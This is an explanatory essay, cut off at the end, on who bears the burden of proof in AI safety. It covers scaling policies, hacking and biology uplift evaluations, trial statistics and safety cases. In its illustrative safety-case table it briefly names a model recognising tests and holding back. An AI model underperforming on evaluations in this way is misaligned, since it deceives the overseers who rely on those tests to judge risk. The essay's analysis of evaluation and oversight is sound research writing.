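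In 2023, contributors to online forums about AI safety argued over what should happen when a test finds no dangerous capabilities. Some objected to what they saw as an emerging norm that a model would be assumed safe unless evaluators found evidence of danger. They thought developers should instead have to give a government body evidence that their models were safe, much as drug companies do for the US Food and Drug Administration.

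The bluntest reply was that this amounted to a ban on AI development, because nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like for an AI model. Critics said that a demand for proof makes sense when people know which designs are safe, because a company can then show that it used one, but that no one had that knowledge about AI. Supporters answered that regulating AI is different from banning it. But they wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt, and they admitted that they couldn't say concretely what evidence would provide it. One of their suggestions was a full or nearly full understanding of how a model makes its decisions.

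Other critics accepted the burden of proof but disliked the comparison with drugs, because the Food and Drug Administration has often kept safe and effective medicines from patients. They preferred a comparison with aviation, which has a better reputation. Others replied that aviation is too easy a case, because people rarely complain that planes are too safe, whereas an AI regulator, like a drug regulator, would face angry critics whichever way it erred. Some also worried that strict rules would hold back responsible developers and let less responsible ones get to powerful AI first.

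The critics seem right about the standard of proof, which raises the same problem as Yampolskiy's. They seem wrong about the burden of proof, because requiring developers to produce evidence doesn't ban anything.

One contributor suggested the term "burden of evidence" instead, and expected that in practice a developer would report that it had made a certain amount of effort to make the model misbehave and found no problems. That is much more achievable, but it is still only a clean result. If it is enough for release, the null hypothesis is still that the model is safe, as it was for the chatbot maker with its 50-request test. To change the null, a regulator would have to ask the developer to show that its tests would probably have found a danger if there were one.

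In *Taking control*, a set of proposals addressed to the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Miotti (2025) makes a similar complaint about responsible scaling policies, under which AI companies voluntarily tie their safeguards to the results of capability tests. He argues that these policies reverse the usual burden of proof in high-risk industries, because auditors have to show that a system is dangerous when the company should have to show that it is safe. He says that waiting for clear evidence that a model already has dangerous capabilities is self-defeating if the danger is extinction. He also doubts that the tests could ever be adequate, because they would need complete lists of dangerous scenarios and capabilities, which nobody has.

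Miotti also wants a ban, but he proposes it separately from the requirement for evidence. He would prohibit training above a certain amount of computing power everywhere except in a single international institution, and would require companies working at a somewhat smaller scale to provide evidence of safety. People can therefore reject the ban and still accept the rule about evidence, which makes his position clearer than a demand for proof that nobody can meet.

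Miotti's charge fits some parts of these policies better than others. Anthropic (2026) describes its original policy of September 2023 as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of capability. On that description, the weaker safeguards stay in place until somebody finds that the model has crossed the threshold, which is what he objects to. But version 2.2, from May 2025, set a presumption of danger, because Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

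Safety was still the default assumption in other parts of the same version. A new model got comprehensive testing only if it was "notably more capable" than the last one tested or if the Responsible Scaling Officer ordered it. "Notably more capable" meant either a large jump in performance on relevant automated tests or six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation. Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks, which it promised only to keep assessing, and none for persuasion, which it thought people didn't yet understand well enough. Anthropic carried the burden of proof, but its own executives decided whether it had met that burden.

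### Anthropic's thresholds in practice

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the baseline for all its models until May 2025. ASL-3 adds stronger protection against people who want to misuse a model for weapons and against criminals or other non-state groups who try to steal it. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about models that capable.

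In early 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the weapons threshold to stay at ASL-2. Anthropic had already noticed some improvement on the proxy tasks, though, and expected later models to approach or cross the threshold. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the next model, Claude Opus 4, was clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 at some of these tasks, and some outside testers said it was qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. This didn't prove that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic could no longer rule that out, so it released the model under ASL-3 as a precaution while it continued to investigate.

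Anthropic did rule out the need for ASL-4 for the same model. The next weapons threshold concerned substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Such a state already has experts, so a model has to be much more capable to cross this threshold. Tests may therefore be able to rule out help at that level even if they are too weak to rule out help for a science graduate.

The main new safeguard against misuse of Anthropic's Opus 4 was a set of separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous information. These models need a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes block legitimate questions. Anthropic also put more than 100 security controls around Opus 4's weights, and said it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. When a false alarm does this little harm and the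 company can reverse the decision, restricting a model makes sense even if the probability of danger is low.

Anthropic anticipated in its 2025 policy that there might be a long period in which models weren't demonstrably close to a threshold but it still couldn't rule out the risk. When it published version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026, it called this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the quick, easy biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests wasn't a strong argument that the risk was high either. Even an extensive wet-lab trial hadn't settled the matter, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish.

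Anthropic's policy was to presume danger, so ambiguous evidence was enough for the company to adopt stronger safeguards. It had also hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But they were not bound to presume danger, and Anthropic conceded that its own uncertainty weakened its case to them.

Version 3.0 also changed what Anthropic would do alone, separating those plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, but it thought the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible without help from governments and other companies. It cited a collective-action problem: if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

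That argument, like Cowen's point about China, concerns the drawbacks and effectiveness of restriction. It may be correct, but it is irrelevant to whether the models are dangerous. This is also an example of a presumption of danger weakening without new evidence of safety. Anthropic presumed danger while precaution had few drawbacks, and it changed the commitment as the expected drawbacks grew.

### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

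OpenAI made a similar decision about biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it treated the model as High and switched on the corresponding safeguards. Fortune (2025) quoted a defender of the decision who couldn't say for sure that the model had the capability but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without such protections. OpenAI later gave the main reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating for the same reason.

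The test results were mixed. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that ChatGPT Agent got four out of ten questions right on one difficult biology test, compared with 1.5 for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. On other tests the two were about equal. Ten questions can't settle much, because a model with a true success rate of 15%, equal to o3's score, would still get four or more right about 5% of the time.

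Both companies acted as if a danger was present because they couldn't show that it was absent. Anthropic had written this default into its policy in advance, while OpenAI described its decision as a precaution it had "chosen" to take. A written default is harder to abandon quietly than a choice made separately for each model, although a company can still rewrite a voluntary policy, as Anthropic did in 2026.

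A year later, OpenAI used the same reasoning about hacking. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and arranged for outside organisations to test the model. This time, much stronger evidence became available in less than four months.

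### How quickly a clean result expires

The AI Security Institute measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to break into. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder ranges, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for the hardest one, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

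Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute had spent five months on the range, and its chief executive said he had expected it to last a lot longer. The institute found that the results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached the Critical level.

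One success would have refuted the claim that these models can't break into such a network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which suggests that it can do it reliably. If its true success rate on this network were 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time.

The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company.

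Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. The institute tested different targets, so the two results don't contradict each other and shouldn't be treated as cancelling out. Together they show that the model can compromise at least one well-defended network but failed to compromise some others. Irregular also found almost no improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol in evasion (52% against 51%), which is a reason to be cautious about how either Astra model would do against defenders who are watching.

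The apparent gap between the two generations depends heavily on the test. In Irregular's simulated network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol already averaged 94% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, so the test could show little improvement. On the institute's range, the older model never succeeded, while the newer one succeeded in every completed run. If a test is far too hard for current models, they can improve a great deal while still failing it, and a later model may then pass without much warning.

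GPT-5.6 Sol's failures were evidence only about that model, with the tools and time the testers gave it. A model from the next generation could break into a well-defended network. Anthropic's 2025 policy tried to allow for such progress by having staff forecast how much a model's scores would rise before the next round of tests, given further training and better elicitation. It also required a new round after six months of improvements in elicitation. That may be too slow for hacking, because the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra only about seven months after the first report of success on the weakly defended network.

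A developer that keeps control of its model can at least test it again and add safeguards if the results get worse. Once the weights are public, retesting and new safeguards no longer help, and other people can go on improving the model for as long as they like.

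## Controlled trials of whether AI helps people do harm

A dangerous-capability test usually measures what a model can do by itself. A capable model might still be little help to a would-be attacker, who may misunderstand good advice or lack the skill to follow it. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do a harmful or dual-use task (one with both peaceful and harmful uses) with AI than without it. The most direct way to measure uplift is to randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare their results.

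### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In summer 2025, a research nonprofit called Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

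The five tasks were pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Active Site chose low-risk materials, but together the tasks resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were told what to achieve and had to work out how. The main outcome, registered in advance, was success at the three core tasks of cell culture, cloning and virus production.

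The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. They relaxed the criterion for virus production after the trial ended but before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI, so the change probably wasn't meant to favour either group.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The p-value was high, at 0.759, because the researchers tested only for a benefit from AI and the AI group did slightly worse.

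The results for individual tasks look a little better for AI. Active Site's plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, reports that 69% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55% of the internet group. The AI group also did slightly better at pipetting, virus production and RNA quantification, and slightly worse at cloning. None of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The cell culture difference was significant among the 128 who attended nearly every session, but the researchers made several comparisons without adjusting for their number.

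### One result under three defaults

The trial had a superiority design, meaning that the researchers looked for evidence against the null hypothesis that people with AI do no better than people without it. In a drug trial, this design puts the burden of proof on the company, which has to show that its drug works. An AI developer has no such burden in a trial of dangerous uplift, because it benefits if the trial finds no effect.

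The same nine successes can also be tested against a presumption of danger. The p-values for the second and third rows below come from the method Hong and colleagues used for their confidence interval.

| Null hypothesis | p-value | Result at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives no uplift | 0.759 | Keep the null |
| AI at least doubles the success rate | about 0.07 | Keep the null |
| AI at least triples the success rate | about 0.01 | Reject the null |

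The result is compatible with the presumption that AI doesn't help novices. It is also compatible with the presumption that AI at least doubles their success, because the confidence interval includes 2. Although the AI group did worse, only nine people succeeded in the whole trial, and as Active Site points out, one or two lucky participants can swing a result like that. But the interval excludes 3, so anyone who presumed that AI at least triples success should give up that presumption, at least for novices using mid-2025 models under these conditions.

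Although the trial couldn't rule out that AI doubled the success rate, it did show that most novices with AI fail at these tasks within eight weeks. The 95% interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about 2% to about 13%. This is strong evidence against the worry that a 2025 chatbot could turn almost anyone into a competent virologist over a summer.

### Choosing the margin

Medical researchers typically reverse the null with a non-inferiority trial. For example, a company whose pill is easier to take than the usual injection may only need to show that the pill isn't much worse. To do so, it has to reject the null that the pill is worse by at least some margin. An AI developer would have to reject the null that uplift is at least as large as the margin, much as the chatbot's testers did with their 200 requests.

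A regulator can't derive the margin from statistics alone. Doubling the success rate adds about 7 successes per 100 people who try if 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, but only one per 10,000 if one in 10,000 would otherwise succeed. How much either increase matters depends on how many people would try and how many others each could kill. A regulator who thinks one extra attacker could cause a pandemic will want a small margin, while one who mainly worries about slowing medical research will accept a larger one. Hong and colleagues set no margin, and "doubles" and "triples" are convenient choices for showing how the conclusion changes. A developer who chose a margin after seeing the interval could say that only a tripling would have been dangerous and claim that the trial had proved its model safe.

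Even with the null reversed, a non-inferiority trial can favor the developer if participants barely use the AI. The two groups will then get similar results, which is what the developer wants, however useful the AI could have been. In the Active Site trial, some people in the AI group hardly used it, and 40% never uploaded an image to it. People who used the AI more didn't do better at cell culture, which suggests that low use may not explain the result. But they might have done better if they had known how to use it well. A regulator who requires a non-inferiority trial would therefore have to check that participants were trying to get as much from the AI as a determined attacker would.

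### How many people it takes

The Active Site researchers expected many more people to succeed than did. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and recruited enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder than they had judged from pilot tests and expert advice.

With so few successes, the trial had much less power than planned. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2. The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, and the odds ratio compares the odds in the two groups. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, an odds ratio of 2 means that about 12% succeed with it. Even for an odds ratio of 3, which means a success rate of about 17% with AI, the trial had only a 73% chance of detecting the effect.

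So "no significant uplift" was a fairly likely result whether or not AI helped moderately. The researchers don't appear to have wanted a weak test. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the large AI companies, but Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design. The original plan also had ample statistical power. A trial run in good faith can still favour its null because the researchers misjudged how hard the tasks were.

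Proving safety can require far larger samples than proving hazard, which makes this problem worse. The statisticians Irwin Bross, in 1985, and Steven Millard, in 1987, are known for this result. Suppose 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, as in this trial. If AI raised that to 40%, a trial with about 30 people in each group would have a 90% chance of detecting the effect. If AI made no difference, researchers would need roughly 500 people in each group for a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling, and about 1,500 to rule out a 50% increase.

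The difference comes from the size of the effects. A hazard may be so large that a small trial finds it, but proof of safety has to rule out every effect above the margin, including those just above it. If the only expected hazard were a doubling, a trial to detect it would also need hundreds of people per group. So the asymmetry doesn't hold in every trial, but it does in most disputes about AI, because people who worry about catastrophe usually want a small margin.

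This counts against both demanding a non-inferiority trial for every model and treating a small superiority trial as reassurance. A regulator who can't get 1,000 volunteers into a laboratory could choose a wider margin, accept weaker evidence, or use an outcome that more people achieve.

### Pooling the tasks

After seeing how few people had completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues built a Bayesian model that combined the results of all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill. They estimate that AI multiplies the success rate at a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the model and its prior, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. For the core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

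The AI group did slightly worse on the core tasks in the raw numbers, but the statistical model gives a 78% probability that AI helped with them. The model also uses results from cell culture and the other tasks, where many more people succeeded and the AI group usually did better. If the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the model implies about a 7% probability that AI at least doubled success at the core tasks.

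That 7% is more useful than the verdicts in the table because a decision-maker can compare it with the cost-based threshold for restriction. If a doubling makes a model dangerous, 7% is low enough to permit the model when the threshold is 10%, but far too high when it is 1%.

The estimate still deserves some caution because the researchers chose this analysis after the main one turned out to be weak, and because it assumes AI has broadly similar effects on different tasks. If AI is good at explaining cell culture but bad at planning cloning, the average effect across the two tasks doesn't tell us much about how it would help someone who has to do both.

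A second analysis looked at how far people got. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This makes it more plausible that AI helped somewhat, though the steps aren't independent pieces of evidence, since someone who fails early can't reach the later ones. Getting further may also matter for a real attacker, who wouldn't have to stop after eight weeks.

### Trials on a computer

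*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, seemed to find the opposite. In this study, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with AI and working with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each used only one of the two.

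Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, so it somewhat more than tripled. The headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of problems, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

The null hypothesis of "no uplift" is clearly false for these problems. But the study can't establish dangerous uplift, because answering a question about virology isn't the same as producing a virus, and even with AI the novices got most answers wrong. The study also had practical flaws, since a few participants found some of the questions online and everyone knew whether they were using AI.

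Zhang and colleagues end by reversing the burden of proof. They want governments and AI developers either to show that models don't make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or to add much stronger safeguards before releasing the models widely. Nearly 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the existing safeguards, which is a good argument for stronger ones if the uplift is dangerous. Whether it is dangerous depends on what happens in a laboratory, which Zhang and colleagues call an urgent open question.

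### Why the trials disagree

Chance probably doesn't explain the gap between the two studies. If the odds ratio on the core laboratory tasks were 4.16, about 23% of the AI group would be expected to succeed, and the Active Site trial would have been very unlikely to produce only four successes in 77.

A more natural explanation is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can't easily get from text. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because watching someone perform a technique makes it easier to copy. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, also concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and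 judge the answers. If so, a trial of novices could understate how much AI would help a more plausible attacker.

But tacit knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. They examined a planning step in the cloning task that people can do entirely on a computer. The original study had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right, but only 12 of them completed the task, which made it look as though most had failed at the hands-on work.

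The reanalysis found that many of the 56 had asked for the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41% of those 29 and 21% of all 56. The 41% may overestimate the success rate for everyone, since people who planned correctly may also have been better at the practical work. Still, some failures that seemed to come from a lack of manual skill came from planning mistakes, which better models could correct. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

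The trial's result might hold for years if hands-on skill were the main obstacle, but if bad advice was a large part of the problem, it could become outdated as quickly as the result of a failed hacking test.

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave a more favourable result for AI, but it had only ten participants. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked employees with no laboratory experience to complete a three-day biology task. Three of the five with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur about 26% of the time. Experts also helped people who got stuck, which makes the results of the second attempts hard to interpret.

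Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical power or formal hypothesis tests. They argue that people vary too much and success is too hard to measure, so researchers should record in detail where participants get stuck and how AI helps. The reanalysis of the Active Site trial shows how valuable such records are. But if a study provides only a detailed description, with no margin or stated power, whoever decides whether to release the model can fall back on what they presumed at the start.

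Choosing a suitable task is also hard. The pilot team thought its task was too easy, because people could mostly do it without AI, which left little room for uplift. They recommend tasks that almost nobody can do without AI. Active Site's core tasks met that condition, but almost nobody could do them with AI either, so there was again little difference to measure.

### What forecasters expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the Active Site trial before they were released, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Thirty were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of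 30% and 40%. The superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, but they still expected AI to double the success rate.

If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes out of 77 would have been about one in a million. So the trial clearly refuted the typical expert's expectation, even though it couldn't reject the null hypothesis of "no uplift" or that of "at least double". Recording the predictions in advance made this visible, since the experts could otherwise have said afterwards that they had never expected much.

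The forecasters also estimated the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them.

That change is modest for such a surprising result, but it seems reasonable because novices with chatbots are only one possible cause of an outbreak, and the estimate was for a year in which models would be much better. The forecasters also disagreed with one another by far more than the estimate changed. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. Their estimates were closer together in the second survey, but they had seen one another's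 forecasts by then, so some of that agreement may have come from following the group.

Parry and colleagues also asked what results from a future trial would change people's minds. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, the median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%. The forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed if the same trial were repeated in 2026 with newer models, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They made these forecasts before the finding that newer models avoid several of the mistakes that held the participants back.

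### Trials and release schedules

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, drew lessons from it in an essay for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The most important was that trials are too slow. AI companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and in its eight weeks in the laboratory alone, companies launched four new frontier models.

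The choice of default therefore matters even before anyone has results. If a company must show that a model is safe before releasing it, and only a trial counts as evidence, the release could be delayed by a year. If the company can release the model and keep it available until someone shows it is dangerous, the trial results will describe a model that many people have already replaced. Righetti proposes a compromise in which researchers run large trials about twice a year and use them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. He thinks finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which he estimates is less than the cost of one of the leading biology benchmarks.

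Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a company can largely reverse, which excludes models with public weights, and to cases where misuse is unlikely enough that a few months of extra risk would be tolerable. He also wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows a need for them, because good safeguards take months to build.

Shorter trials are possible for some questions. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a piece of AI training software run faster. Those who used Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that users of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached in eight. The pilot didn't compare AI with no AI, and its task was AI research, not weapons work. A similar design could quickly show whether a new model helps people more than one already studied in a long trial, at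 least for work that people can do at a computer.

It would be much harder to run a trial on whether AI helps experts design new weapons, which was the question about Claude Mythos 5.1. Righetti notes that experts are harder to recruit than novices, that success in original research is harder to define, and that the work needs closer oversight. Small samples would be a particular problem. Suppose 10% of experts could complete a difficult design task without AI and 50% could with it. A trial with ten experts in each group would miss an effect that large slightly more than half the time.

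## Safety cases

Someone has to explain why the result of a capability test or trial means a system is safe enough to use. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, the company that built the system usually does this by writing a safety case, which argues from evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The idea spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules was enough to ensure safety.

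Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, propose using safety cases for the most capable AI systems. The starting assumption is that a system is "unsafe unless convincing arguments are made to the contrary". The developer therefore has to produce the evidence and persuade the reader. If there is a gap in the argument, the developer has not met the burden of proof, even if nobody has found any danger. A list of tests the system passed isn't a safety case, because the developer also has to explain why passing them shows that the system is safe.

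One reason to have developers write safety cases is that they know their systems better than anyone else. Buhl and colleagues want each developer to use its expertise and resources to choose methods that suit its own system. The requirement would cover few firms, since only a handful of private companies currently meet their definition of a frontier developer, which excludes businesses that build products on those companies' models. Buhl and colleagues also expect developers to find gaps in their own reasoning when they have to write it down. They admit that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

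### A small safety case

Suppose a developer wants to release a chatbot to the public. The top claim in the developer's safety case is that the chatbot won't significantly help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. The developer uses an inability argument, arguing that the model can't do the harm even if somebody tries to get it to. The argument has four sub-claims, each with its own evidence and each open to defeaters, which are reasons that would undercut it.

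| Sub-claim | Evidence | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The model could help only by getting people past one of six difficult steps | Interviews with weapons experts | An expert describes a route that avoids all six |
| A model able to do that would score at least 60% on the developer's tests | Experts' judgement of what each test requires | A model that scores 40% turns out to help people in a laboratory |
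| This model can score only 35% | Results from skilled testers, using a version that doesn't refuse | The model recognised the tests and held back |
| Nobody will raise its score to 60% while it is available | Forecasts of gains from better prompts and tools | Someone steals the weights and trains the model further |

The argument works only if all four sub-claims are true. If the developer is 95% sure of each one, and they are independent, there is about an 81% chance that all four are true. If one were false, the top claim might still be true, but the developer would no longer have a reason to believe it.

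Suppose that the developer's next model scores 75%. The third sub-claim is false for this model, so the inability argument fails. The score doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because the second sub-claim, that dangerous models score at least 60%, allows harmless models to score that high too. Most novices in the Active Site trial failed in the laboratory even with help from models that had extensive knowledge of biology. But the developer no longer has a safety case, so it can't release the model if it bears the burden of proof. If a regulator had to prove danger instead, a score of 75% wouldn't be enough to stop the release.

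The developer could reasonably respond by writing harder tests if they are closer to the real work, as a laboratory trial would be. But a developer that replaces its tests every time a model passes them, and never concludes that a model is dangerous, is presuming safety in practice.

Buhl and colleagues suggest that once models have dangerous capabilities, developers could change their argument and claim that their safeguards are effective or that the model won't use its capabilities to cause catastrophic harm. These arguments are harder to make, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to give reliable assurance about such systems.

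An inability argument can weaken well before it fails. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### What "acceptably safe" requires

A safety case needs a standard of proof as well as a burden of proof. In a purely illustrative example, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the system has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people.

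No developer could show this by watching the system. If the true risk were exactly at the limit, it would take about 30 million years to have a 95% chance of seeing such an event. So the developer has to rely on an argument, which could be wrong. The small safety case above has a 19% chance that at least one step is false. If a false step meant a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty event, the overall risk would be about 1 in 5,400 per year, nearly 2,000 times the limit. To stay within the limit, the developer would have to be 99.99% sure of the whole argument. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of an argument that depends on expert interviews.

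British safety regulation uses a more flexible standard, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company can stop reducing a risk once the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity of an existential catastrophe seems to be infinite, and suggest that this principle eases the problem. That isn't clear, because no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite loss, so somebody still has to assign the loss a finite value, as with the threshold based on costs.

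Feakins and colleagues say that regulators, users and developers all need to decide how much risk they will tolerate. A "risk owner" then either accepts the remaining risk or spends more to reduce it. Carmakers can follow an international standard for this process, but AI developers have no equivalent. An AI company that acts as its own risk owner accepts a risk on behalf of everyone else, which is the arrangement Hansson objected to.

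### How the presumption of safety comes back

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod fleet a few years earlier, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss for the government. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to support what they already believed. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

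The burden of proof was formally on those who said the aircraft was safe, but in practice they presumed it was, and the missing evidence didn't count against them.

The engineer Nancy Leveson thinks the format itself encourages this. In a 2011 critique, she argued that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system was unsafe. Buhl and colleagues cite her among critics who say that safety cases can give false assurance because they are so difficult to write adequately or review properly.

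Confirmation bias can affect even an honest developer. In the small safety case, someone had to choose 60% as the score that a dangerous model would reach. If the developer had already seen the 35% result and wanted to release the model, it might not have thought a lower cut-off worth considering.

The presumption of safety can also return when a developer leaves out part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for AI safety cases that contains the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. The template links this claim directly to evidence but gives no argument for why the tests would probably have found the relevant ability if the model had it. Without that argument, reviewers have to accept the clean result or find the ability themselves, which shifts the burden of proof to them.

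One proposed remedy is a "risk case". Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would focus on risk. An influential 2024 paper on AI safety cases by Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea. It suggested that reviewers should read the developer's safety case alongside a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have already reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them.

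A good reason not to replace safety cases with risk cases is that people may treat a weak argument for danger as evidence of safety, which would again put the burden of proof on those arguing that the system is dangerous. This problem doesn't arise if the developer must still make a convincing safety case, because reviewers then hear both sides. But it is hard to find someone capable of writing the risk case, since that person needs plenty of time and more access than the outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 had.

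### Testing at the end or controlling hazards throughout

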